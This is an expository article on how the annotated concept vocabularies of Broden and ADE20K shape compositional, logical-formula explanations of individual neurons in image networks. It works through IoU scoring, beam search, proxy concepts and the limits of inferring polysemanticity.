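# How the annotated concept vocabulary shapes compositional explanations of neurons

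## How a labeled dataset becomes a formula for a neuron

A compositional explanation is a logical formula over named visual concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that describes what one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Researchers run the network on images in which people have already outlined the water, the rivers and so on, then search for the combination of outlines that best matches the places where the neuron is active. The formula can therefore use only concepts that people chose to annotate, and it depends on how they drew the outlines, so some of what it seems to show about the neuron may instead reflect the dataset.

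Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel applies one learned filter at every position of its input. In this literature, each channel counts as one neuron. Its output for an image is a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values wherever the image contains something the neuron responds to. Training doesn't name what the neuron responds to, so the name has to come from outside the network.

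### One concept per neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that later methods build on. It treats each neuron as if it were a segmentation program, which marks the pixels that show a given thing, and looks for the concept the neuron marks best. To compare neurons with concepts, the paper introduced Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colors to whole scenes. The images used for this comparison are called the probing dataset, and the network need not have seen them in training. For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows.

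1. Run the network on every probing image and store the neuron's activation map.
2. Pool the activation values from all images and positions, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. In symbols, the threshold T for a neuron with activation a satisfies P(a > T) = 0.005. Every neuron gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's annotations. Maps in deep layers are much coarser than the photograph, so bilinear interpolation fills in the missing values with weighted averages of the neighboring ones.
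4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. Over all the images, these pixels make up the neuron mask.
5. Compare the neuron mask with each concept mask, the set of pixels that carry the label for that concept. The concept with the best match becomes the neuron's label.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two masks match. It is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Both counts are totals over the whole dataset, so the score for a neuron and a concept is a single ratio, not an average of per-image scores. Broden merges several older datasets, and some of its images have no labels for a given category, such as textures. Bau and colleagues therefore scored textures using only images with at least one texture label. Otherwise, responding to stripes in images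 where no one had labeled them would lower a neuron's score.

Dividing by the union penalizes concepts that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds only to dogs and cats. Recall, the share of the neuron's activity that a concept covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of the concept that the neuron covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "dog", so only "pet" is perfect on both measures and has an IoU of 1.

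In an invented example, a dataset has ten images of 100 by 100 pixels, 100,000 pixels in all, and a neuron's mask covers 500 of them. Annotators marked 1,200 pixels as "water", and 150 of those lie in the mask. The union is 500 + 1,200 − 150 = 1,550 pixels, so the IoU is 150/1,550, or about 0.097. They marked 2,000 other pixels as "river", and 200 of those lie in the mask, so the IoU for "river" is 200/2,300, or about 0.087. If no other concept has a higher IoU, the neuron's label is "water".

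These scores are very low, and real ones are not much higher. This is partly because the neuron mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels by construction. If a concept covers 5% of them, its IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the neuron's strongest responses all fall inside the concept. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept when their IoU exceeded 0.04. They reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable.

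Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgment. Raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, among neurons for which people had found a good description, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to the vocabulary, because Broden's colors and textures described only a minority of the neurons there well.

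Neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions in the same space do, at least for the concepts in Broden. This gives some reason to expect that a single neuron will match a nameable concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer's 256 neurons with random rotations of them, which are mixtures that carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%.

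### From one concept to a formula

A single label is a crude description. A neuron may respond to rivers only when they are not blue, or to several kinds of place that have no common name in the dataset. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU score and enlarged the set of candidate explanations. Their definition of a formula is inductive:

- every concept in the vocabulary is a formula;
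- if A and B are formulas, then so are A AND B, A OR B, and NOT A.

Each formula has its own mask, computed pixel by pixel from the concept masks. The mask of A AND B contains the pixels in both masks, the mask of A OR B contains the pixels in either, and the mask of NOT A contains all pixels outside A. A neuron's explanation is the formula with at most N concepts whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron mask. When N = 1, this is the same as Network Dissection.

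In the invented example, "water OR river" has a mask of 3,200 pixels and shares 350 with the neuron mask, so its score is 350/3,350, or 0.104. Suppose 1,400 of the 3,200 pixels also carry the label "blue", but only 30 of the 350 shared pixels do. Then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" keeps 1,800 pixels, 320 of them shared with the neuron mask. The score rises to 320/1,980, or 0.162, because most of the removed pixels were ones where the neuron was inactive.

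There are too many possible formulas to try them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count the formulas that can be built from left to right, adding one new concept at a time. With the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion such formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. The search starts from the ten best single concepts, combines each with every concept in the vocabulary using every connective, scores the roughly 33,000 results, keeps the best ten, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length. Beam search is not guaranteed to find the best formula, and La Rosa and Gilpin found that it misses the optimum for 10 to 40% of neurons when concepts overlap.

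Because the search builds formulas from left to right, some of them repeat concepts. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons responds to Mediterranean-looking streets, and its explanation begins "(medina OR kasbah OR alley) AND building" and continues "OR kasbah OR medina". The search could attach "building" only to the whole formula so far, so it had to add "kasbah" and "medina" again to exempt them from that condition. A person would write this more simply as "medina OR kasbah OR (alley AND building)".

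The main vision experiment used the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on Places365 to recognize types of scene. The probing images came from ADE20K, a set of annotated scene photographs that forms part of Broden. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and leveled off beyond that. In the best-known case, unit 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula with up to ten concepts includes bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court, and excludes football field and railing. Someone who saw only the single-concept label would take the neuron for a bullring detector, but it responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

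The gains vary a lot from neuron to neuron, as a few of Mu and Andreas's published examples show.

| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 16 | indoor ice skating rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 30 | balcony interior | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
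| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

For unit 30, the concepts after the third amount to "not door, not curtain, not armchair" and raise the score by only 0.001. Some increase was to be expected whatever the neuron does, because a limit of ten concepts allows every formula that a limit of three allows, so the best available score can't fall. The average score of 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that neurons really compute ten-part rules. Unit 106 is better evidence, because its added concepts belong together, which a person can confirm by looking at the images.

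An OR is also ambiguous. It can join several names for one general thing, as with the sports grounds, or unrelated things, in which case the neuron is polysemantic. The score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Mu and Andreas examined 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

### Several ranges of activation

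Both methods use only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the search to lower activations. They divided all of a neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset into five groups with K-Means, which gathers values around a chosen number of centers. The lowest and highest values in each group set an activation range, numbered from 1 (the weakest activations) to 5 (the strongest). Each range has its own neuron mask, made up of the pixels whose activations fall inside it, and its own search for the formula with the best IoU, so each neuron receives five formulas.

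This would have been slow, since the original search took more than an hour per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by using the sizes and bounding boxes of the masks to compute an optimistic estimate of each candidate's IoU, then skipping candidates whose estimate is too low for them to be selected. Over 100 neurons, this cut the average number of formulas that needed an exact score from 39,656 to 129 and gave the same result as the full beam search.

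Weaker activations seem to affect the network's predictions. When La Rosa and colleagues blanked out the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of the predictions changed, and blanking out any one of ranges 2 to 5 changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. One neuron's formulas describe streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises, while another's move between windmills, closets and amusement parks.

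A high IoU is informative only in comparison with what an unspecialized neuron would get in the same activation range. On ResNet-18 with ADE20K, the mean IoU was 0.27 in range 1, then 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 in ranges 2 to 5, but the higher score does not make the range 1 formulas the best. They are typically unions of colors such as "black OR blue OR grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks. In a sample of 128 neurons, they classed 93% of the range 1 formulas as default answers of this sort, along with 37% in range 2 and practically none above that. Weak activations and common colors both cover many pixels, so their masks overlap heavily by chance.

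Later experiments also use the five ranges. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) report results for each range, with formulas of at most three concepts and a beam size of five.

### Where people's labels enter

Steps 1 to 4 of the procedure depend only on the network and the choice of images. The labels enter through two inputs to the search.

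The list of concepts determines which words a formula may contain, so, as Mu and Andreas point out, a feature that nobody annotated cannot appear in an explanation. If "blue" were missing from the list in the invented example, the neuron would respond as little to blue water as before, but the formula could no longer express this. The score would drop back from 0.162 to 0.104 unless another listed concept covered the same pixels.

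The other is the set of masks, which mark where each word applies. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the method needs the precise location of every concept in every probing image, and that human annotation at this scale is costly and prone to inconsistency. Suppose the annotators in the example had outlined only half of the river, or 1,000 pixels, with 60 of them in the neuron mask. "Water OR river" would then score 210/2,490, or 0.084. Adding "river" would now lower the score from the 0.097 for "water" alone, even though the word list and the neuron's responses are unchanged.

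## What Broden and ADE20K allow a formula to say

The word list and the masks in Mu and Andreas's experiments come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Its makers assembled it from five existing datasets, so its vocabulary depends on what other people had chosen to annotate.

### Five datasets and six kinds of concept

ADE20K, also called ADE, supplies Broden's scenes and many of its objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds objects, Pascal-Part adds parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures. The counts below come from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), and the examples come from a figure by Bau and colleagues.

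| Category | Example | Classes | Source | Average images per class | Where the label applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | flower | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | headboard | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | metal | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 | whole image |
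| Color | pink | 11 | computed | 59,250 | every pixel |

The six rows add up to 1,376 classes, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197. The difference probably comes from words that belong to more than one category, such as "door", which could be an object in a room or a part of a car. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with Network Dissection assigns each such word to the category where it has the most coverage.

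### What the merging keeps

Broden's source datasets name things differently, so Broden merges their labels until every class corresponds to an English word. Labels that share a synonym become one class, unless the synonym is one of 29 exempted as too general. "Machine" is exempt because it can mean a car, so merging on it could join cars with quite different machines. Broden also ignores words for position, such as "left" and "top", and drops every label with fewer than ten samples.

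Zhou and colleagues illustrate the result with a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden the pixel has three labels: "cat", "leg" and "black". The first two cover cats and legs from all the source datasets, and the third comes from the automatic color labels. The formula "cat AND leg" recovers part of the original label by picking out the legs of cats, but it can't distinguish front legs from hind legs. If a neuron responded only to the front legs of cats, and these made up half of all the cat-leg pixels, "cat AND leg" would have an IoU of only 0.5, although the original annotation contained exactly the right label.

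Merging doesn't extend to scenes and colors. The released code adds a suffix to their names, which keeps the color orange separate from the fruit and the street scene separate from the street object. Published formulas usually omit the suffix, so the reader has to guess which kind of mask a word refers to.

### Three ways of labeling a pixel

That guess matters because a scene label covers the whole image, so in a photograph with the scene label "bedroom", the ceiling and the carpet count as "bedroom" too. If beds fill a fifth of the pixels in such photographs, a neuron that responds to every bed in them and to nothing else has an IoU of 0.2 with "bedroom". Its IoU with the object label "bed" can be much higher because that label covers only the bed. The two kinds of label are most useful together. Four of the 512 neurons that Mu and Andreas explained received the formula "pillow OR (bed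 AND bedroom)", in which "bedroom" limits "bed" to beds in bedrooms.

Texture labels also cover whole images, so Broden has no outline of, say, a chequered floor inside a larger scene. This is less of a problem when a texture fills the photograph.

A program, not a human annotator, made Broden's color masks. It gives each pixel one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. To choose, it uses a table derived from Google Images that lists how likely each name is for each combination of red, green and blue values, and it picks the most likely one. Because it uses only the pixel's own values, it can label a white wall in deep shadow "grey". "Blue" in a formula therefore means that the photograph is blue at that point, whatever the color of the thing photographed.

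Colors are also the only concepts present everywhere. The average color occurs in 59,250 images and the average object in 491.

The kinds of label also limit what AND can do. In ADE's main annotation, each pixel belongs to one object, so the mask of "car AND person" is normally empty even if the dataset has many images of people standing next to cars. AND is mainly useful for combining labels from different categories, joining an object with a color, a part or a scene.

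### Images that lack a whole category of labels

Each source dataset has labels for only some of the six categories. A texture photograph in Broden has only texture and color labels, while a street scene from ADE may show a chequered flag that nobody labeled "chequered". Based on the averages in the table, there are 47 textures with about 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 images can have a texture label. The whole collection has at least 59,250 images, so nearly nine in ten have no texture label.

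Network Dissection applies its rule for textures to every category, so a concept's score counts only images with at least one label from that concept's category. Suppose, for example, that a neuron mask has 500 pixels, of which 100 lie in the texture photographs. "Chequered" covers 300 pixels in those photographs and shares 60 with the neuron mask. Over the texture photographs, the IoU is 60/(100 + 300 − 60), or 0.176. Over all the images, it would be 60/(500 + 300 − 60), or 0.081, and some of the mask's 400 pixels outside the texture photographs might well lie on unlabelled chequered things.

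The released code applies the restriction only to whole images. According to a comment in the code, also ignoring the unlabeled pixels inside an image that has some labels of the category "does not work that well". If annotators outlined the wheels of a car but skipped the legs of a chair beside it, the image counts as labeled for parts, so a neuron that responds to the chair legs gets a lower score for "leg".

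The activation threshold comes from all the images, but the IoUs for textures and objects come from different subsets of them. The program compares these IoUs and gives the neuron the label with the highest one. A neuron could therefore get a texture label partly because it rarely exceeds its threshold on anything else in the texture photographs.

For a single concept, it is at least clear which images to use, but this is not clear for a formula that mixes categories, such as "chequered OR car". Broden has no images with both texture and object labels, so a sum over those would be empty. A sum over images with either kind of label brings back the original problem, because every unlabeled chequered thing in a street scene would again lower the neuron's score.

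AND and NOT cause more trouble. Broden's material and part labels come from different photographs, so the mask of "metal AND headboard" is empty and its IoU is zero for every neuron. "Headboard AND NOT metal" has the same mask as "headboard", so the added condition looks informative but has no effect. A negation can also be false. Pascal photographs have no scene labels, so "car AND NOT street" would include every car in them, even those parked in a street.

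### ADE20K on its own

Most of these problems disappear if all the images come from one source that covers several categories. Mu and Andreas used only the ADE20K images, with Broden's labels for scenes, objects, parts and colors. They probably chose ADE20K because its scene photographs suit a network trained to recognize scenes, and because labels from all four categories can occur in the same image. The mask for a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" then roughly matches the formula's literal meaning.

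Some images are still only partly labeled. The code that reads ADE for Network Dissection allows for images that lack part outlines and images that lack a usable scene name. Mu and Andreas define their IoU as a sum over all inputs, without restricting them by category, although their vision code extends a PyTorch version of Network Dissection. Under that definition, a neuron that responds to legs in a photograph without part outlines scores lower on "leg", whereas Network Dissection's original rule would have left the photograph out. The effect should be largest for parts, since every image has color labels and nearly all should have scene and object labels.

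The restriction left Mu and Andreas with 1,105 concepts, 92 fewer than the whole of Broden, and most of the missing ones are the textures and materials. A formula from their experiments can include terms for a headboard, a bedroom and the color brown, but none from the materials list and none for a pattern.

Broden uses the July 2016 release of ADE20K, but papers on image segmentation use other versions, and the name alone doesn't show which one. The 150-class version keeps only the most frequent classes, and the 847-class version includes many rarer ones. Both list only things to mark in an image, not scene types or colors. Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts include 468 scenes and 11 colors, which leaves 626 objects and parts. The 847-class version therefore has fewer entries than their vocabulary but more names for things.

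The explanations also use fewer concepts than the list contains. When Mu and Andreas allowed one concept per neuron, each concept used was assigned to 2.61 neurons on average, so about 200 different concepts covered 512 neurons. "Pool table" was the label of 15 neurons and "house" of 12. With three concepts per formula, 97% of the formulas were unique, which Mu and Andreas read as a sign that neurons are highly specialized. That may be right, but the number of possible formulas had also grown from 1,105 to billions, so two neurons with nearly the same behavior could easily receive formulas that differ in one word.

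### Kinds of concept that are thin or absent

Patterns are the clearest case of a thin category. Broden's 47 textures have names like "polka-dotted", "honeycombed", "paisley" and "cobwebbed", and all come from a dataset of texture photographs. MIT CSAIL, where Broden originated, published a list of labels for one network layer. In that list, neurons with these four labels have an IoU of about 0.02, half the Network Dissection threshold for a detector. Mu and Andreas, who used no texture concepts, found a neuron that responds to vertical rails and noted that Broden has no annotation for them.

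The vocabulary has no category for shapes. This matters most in a network's early layers, where, according to Bau and colleagues, shapes and textures emerge. In the first layer of AlexNet, people could agree on a description for 57 of the 96 neurons. Zhou and colleagues class 36 of these as color units, 19 as texture units and 2 as object units, but they have no class for neurons that detect edges or curves. In a higher layer, a neuron that people described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk". The missing category matters less in the last convolutional layer, where 114 of 194 describable neurons count as object units and only 23 as texture units. Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of their network, so the vocabulary probably suits their neurons better than neurons in earlier layers.

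A formula can't express relations between objects, such as a lamp above a table, even though outlines of both exist and a program could compare their positions. The merging removed words such as "left" from the labels, and Mu and Andreas deferred connectives such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. None of the six categories covers actions either.

The vocabulary covers specialist subjects poorly because the photographs mostly show rooms, streets, everyday objects and surfaces. Most of these words would be useless for a network trained on X-rays or satellite images. The minimum of ten samples also removes rare things from the list, and a word that just meets it can only reach a low IoU. Judging by the table, ADE has roughly 18,000 images with a scene label. An object that appears in ten of them and fills a tenth of each covers about 0.006% of the pixels. A neuron mask covers 0.5%, so the IoU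 can't exceed about 0.011, however well the neuron detects the object. Such a word can still enter a formula as an extra term after OR, but it will almost never be a neuron's best single label.

### Why the list is hard to extend

The gaps would matter less if new concepts were easy to add. Mu and Andreas list the cost of annotation among the limitations of their method, and the table of categories gives some sense of the labor involved. Multiplying the number of object classes by the average number of images per class gives about 287,000 pairs of an object and an image containing it. The same calculation gives about 200,000 pairs for parts. Annotators had to draw at least one outline, and often several, for nearly every pair. Scene labels need only one decision per image, and colors need no human work, which is why they can cover every image.

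To add "vertical rails" properly, annotators would have to search every ADE20K photograph for rails, including the thousands that contain none, and outline each one they found. The method treats a concept as absent from every unlabeled pixel in the images it scores, so each rail they overlooked would count as an error by the neuron.

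## When the right concept is missing

ADE20K has no annotations for vertical rails, so the formula for Mu and Andreas's rails neuron combines other concepts, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have little in common except their vertical parts: cradles have bars, fire escapes have railings, and a bus seen from the side has a row of window posts.

Here "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape" are proxy concepts, which are available concepts that enter a formula because they overlap with one that is missing or badly labeled. The search counts pixels without using the words' meanings, so it doesn't favor proxies that a person would find sensible.

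### How proxies get into a formula

In an invented example, a neuron mask has 1,000 pixels, all on vertical rails. Three concept masks overlap with it but not with each other. "Fire escape" has 300 of its 500 pixels in the neuron mask, "cradle" has 300 of its 600, and "bus" has 200 of its 400.

| Formula | Pixels in its mask | Shared with the neuron mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire escape | 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.25 |
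| fire escape OR cradle | 1,100 | 600 | 1,500 | 0.40 |
| fire escape OR cradle OR bus | 1,500 | 800 | 1,700 | 0.47 |
| vertical rails (not annotated) | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.83 |

The search starts with "fire escape" because it scores higher alone than "cradle" (0.23) or "bus" (0.17). Adding each of the other two then raises the score. The final formula covers 800 of the 1,000 active pixels, but nearly half of its mask lies where the neuron is inactive. If annotators had outlined "vertical rails" with 1,200 pixels that include the whole neuron mask, that concept alone would score 0.83. Joining any of the proxies to it by OR would not raise the score, because this would add only inactive pixels.

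A proxy can raise a score with little overlap. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the neuron mask and their union has U pixels. Another concept, disjoint from the formula, has s active pixels and e inactive ones. Joining it by OR changes the score from I/U to (I + s)/(U + e), which is an increase exactly when s/e is greater than I/U. For "bus" in the example, s/e is 200/200, or 1, which is above the formula's score of 0.40. Real formulas start with much lower scores. The mean IoU with one concept in Mu and Andreas's network was 0.059, so about one active pixel for every 17 inactive ones is enough. The concept must still score higher than the other candidates to be chosen, but the search has over a thousand to choose from.

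### A missing word can look like polysemanticity

A neuron that responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes for three unrelated reasons could have the same formula and scores as a rails detector, so you can't distinguish the two from the overlaps alone.

The photographs can help show whether the neuron detects rails or is polysemantic. If it detects rails, its active pixels should lie on the bars of a cradle and not on the bedding. The 200 active pixels that the formula misses should lie on other things with rails, such as gates and cages. If the neuron is polysemantic, those 200 pixels could lie on anything.

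To make this comparison, La Rosa and Gilpin shorten the formula and collect images where the neuron is active but the shortened formula doesn't hold. They compare these with images where the neuron is active and a concept from the full formula is present, highlighting the concept's mask. If the leftover activity looks like something that the concept only roughly describes, the vocabulary is probably missing a better word. In one case, human-drawn and model-drawn masks led to different concepts for the same neuron, on different images, but the images shared a visible pattern that had no name in the vocabulary. The procedure depends on a person noticing what the images share, and it favors images with large masks, so it could miss a feature that is always small.

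The vocabulary includes "railing", which appears after NOT in the formulas for the sports-ground neuron and the Mediterranean-street neuron. A rails detector ought to respond to railings, but the published formula for the rails neuron doesn't include the word. Mu and Andreas show only three terms for this neuron, so "railing" might have come later. Alternatively, the outlines of whole railings may fit the neuron mask poorly, or the neuron may respond to something narrower than rails in general.

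One of their experiments seems relevant but doesn't settle the question. When they pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, the network's prediction could change to "fire escape", depending on the cradle's size and position. But a polysemantic neuron could also produce this effect, since anything that activates it favors the same predictions. A better test would use rails that belong to none of the three concepts, such as the bars of a cage.

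### How a person sorted 128 neurons

Of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas checked by hand, 88 (69%) counted as meaningful and 40 (31%) as polysemantic. They divided the 88 as follows:

- 50 respond to a recognizable kind of thing, and the words in the formula are related in meaning, as with towers or bathrooms;
- 28 respond to something visually consistent, but the words are not obviously related, as with the rails neuron;
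- 10 are specializations, which respond to a narrower version of an annotated concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The 28 neurons in the middle group are the most likely to have proxies in their formulas. Mu and Andreas also published the first 40 neurons of the layer without selecting among them, and at least nine of these have the note "perceptual only", which marks the same kind of case. Six of them are in this table.

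| Neuron | What Mu and Andreas saw | Best single concept (IoU) | Best formula of up to three (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | debris | shelf (0.033) | slum OR toilet OR pantry (0.062) |
| 14 | fences, horizontal lines | boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) |
| 27 | dome-like things | cockpit (0.032) | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct (0.054) |
| 32 | red things | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) |
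| 36 | complex white structures | boat (0.041) | boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier (0.062) |
| 38 | things on grass | lighthouse (0.034) | lighthouse OR bullring OR batter's box (0.060) |

Neuron 32 suggests that an odd formula doesn't always mean the vocabulary lacks the right concept. "Red" is in the vocabulary and is the best single concept, but when the search can use three concepts, it replaces "red" with three kinds of place that are often red. Perhaps the neuron responds only to large red surfaces, while the color mask includes every red pixel in the dataset.

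Judging the neurons only by the words in their formulas would have given a much higher estimate of polysemanticity. If the 40 polysemantic neurons also have formulas with unrelated words, as one would expect, then 68 of the 128 formulas (53%) look like lists of unrelated things. Looking at the images reduced the estimate to 31%.

A better vocabulary would therefore change the split among the 88 more than the overall 69%. With a mask for vertical rails, the rails neuron would move from the group of 28 to the group of 50, but Mu and Andreas had already counted it as meaningful. The count of specializations would change too. If annotators had outlined "muddy water", that phrase alone might explain some of the neurons whose explanations now include a NOT.

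The overall figure depends more on the inspector. A person may fail to see what a set of images has in common, especially if it has no everyday name, and so call a neuron polysemantic when it isn't. They may also see a common feature where there is none, since descriptions such as "debris" and "complex white structures" are loose enough to fit many sets of images. Mu and Andreas give no rate of agreement between independent inspectors. Sampling error alone makes the 31% uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

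Two neurons in the published list show how much the judgment can depend on the images. The formulas for neurons 3 and 17 both include auditorium, conference center, indoor movie theater, proscenium theater and silver screen. Mu and Andreas described neuron 3 as a screen detector, with related words and a consistent appearance. They described neuron 17 as responding to flat areas and marked it "perceptual only", although its words are related in much the same way.

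People can also rate vague explanations too highly. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate explanations of a network that identifies bird species. One method often gave only "bird" as the explanation. Its explanations scored 3.22 out of 5 for how well the concepts matched the level of detail in the images, about the same as the 3.27 for more specific explanations. In some highly rated cases, most of the images highlighted only a head or a wing.

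### Adding concepts can't lower the best possible score

If proxies appear because the vocabulary lacks the right concepts, the obvious remedy is to add concepts and see whether the score rises. Under certain conditions, adding concepts can't lower the score.

Let V be the old vocabulary and V′ a larger one that contains every concept in V. The images, the neuron mask, the old concept masks and the maximum length N all stay the same. Let L be the best formula with at most N concepts from V.

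1. Every concept in L is also in V′, so L is still an allowed formula.
2. The mask of L depends only on the masks of its own concepts, which haven't changed, so its IoU is the same as before.
3. An exact search of V′ returns the formula with the highest IoU. Since L is one of the candidates, the result scores at least as high as L.

If the score rises, the highest-scoring formula must contain at least one new concept, because otherwise it could already have been built from V.

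The argument holds only for an exact search. The usual beam search can end with a lower score when concepts are added. Suppose that in the rails example the search keeps only one formula at each step, and someone adds the concept "structure". Its mask has 3,500 pixels and contains the neuron mask and all three old concept masks, so its IoU is 1,000/3,500, or 0.29, and the search picks it over "fire escape" at the first step. Adding an old concept with OR changes nothing, while AND or AND NOT lowers the score. The search therefore stops at 0.29 and never reaches the formula that scored 0.47.

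A wider beam makes such losses less likely, and those La Rosa and Gilpin found with a beam size of five were small on average. For the ResNet-18 neurons where beam and exact search disagreed, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with exact search.

### What a higher score shows

Adding concepts can't lower the best score in an exact search, so some increase is unsurprising when many are added. A higher score means that, on these images, a formula with at least one new concept matches the neuron mask better than any formula without one. The neuron may still not represent the new concept, which could just be a closer proxy for what it does represent.

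The match can also be accidental. Suppose each irrelevant concept independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving on the current best formula. With 1,000 such concepts, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Combining concepts creates more chances for accidental matches. With three connectives and formulas of up to three concepts, expanding the vocabulary from 1,105 concepts to 1,205 adds about 3.6 billion formulas to the original 12 billion.

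The size of the increase and the form of the new formula both matter. In the rails example, one word replaces three and raises the score from 0.47 to 0.83, which would be hard to attribute to chance. An extra term that adds 0.001 is much weaker evidence, and only a significance test or a new set of images could show whether the gain is real.

La Rosa and Gilpin tried this remedy on neuron 1 of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. With a vocabulary of 150 ADE20K classes, the neuron's formula was "trade name", a class for brand names and the like, with an IoU of 0.093. The images suggested shops or shop windows, which the vocabulary did not include. After they added shop-related concepts, the new formula used them and had a higher IoU.

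Mu and Andreas's list of 1,105 concepts did include the missing one, "shop window". They studied the last convolutional layer of the same kind of network, trained on the same dataset, so their neuron 1 is probably the same one. Its best single concept was "shop window", with an IoU of 0.045. The two studies' scores aren't comparable, because they used different masks and activation ranges. But the results suggest that whether this neuron gets "trade name" or "shop window" depends partly on which version of ADE20K's labels the researchers used.

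La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the explanation stays faithful when users add concepts, because users change only the vocabulary and the search discards any concept that fits the neuron worse than the existing ones. This protects against plainly wrong suggestions, but less well against accidental matches and closer proxies, especially since La Rosa and Gilpin chose the new words after looking at the images on which the formula is scored. The proof above also doesn't apply directly here, because their masks came from a segmentation model that may redraw its other masks when a name is added.

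"Shop window" may itself be a proxy. When Mu and Andreas allowed up to three concepts, their formula for neuron 1 was "shop window OR pantry OR outdoor liquor store", and they described what they saw as windows and shelves. A pantry has shelves of goods but no shop window. The neuron might respond to rows of displayed goods, a concept missing from both vocabularies.

### A poor formula doesn't rule out a concept

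Researchers often treat a neuron as uninterpretable when its best IoU is below 0.04, a cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for the narrower claim that a neuron detects a given concept. Four of the six neurons in the table above (5, 14, 27 and 38) fall below 0.04 when the formula contains one concept and above it when the formula contains three. Whether these neurons count as interpretable therefore depends on which formulas the researchers allowed.

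Mu and Andreas suggest three reasons why their formulas leave much of the neurons' behavior unexplained: noisy activations, errors by the neurons, and concepts absent from Broden. Any of the three could cause a low IoU. Mu and Andreas also warn against taking the absence of an explanation as proof that a model doesn't encode a concept or a bias. This matters most in an audit. If a network had learned to rely on hospital logos, and nobody had outlined logos in the annotated images, a search of every neuron could find no sign of it.

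The missing concept may not have a name at all. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks and people often solve problems differently. One of their examples is a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might do this by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A list of concepts written beforehand would probably not have included that method.

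A concept can also be spread over many neurons. The network has then learned the concept, but no single neuron has a good formula for it, and annotating more concepts would not change that.

### A high IoU doesn't make a neuron interpretable

A high IoU also doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is interpretable or that it helps the network perform well. Mu and Andreas tested the link between IoU and performance. For each neuron, they measured how often the network correctly classified the inputs on which the neuron was active, and compared this accuracy with the neuron's IoU.

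In the scene-recognition network, neurons' IoUs correlated positively with accuracy (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts). The other network did language inference, deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implied a second, the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In that network the correlation was negative (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts).

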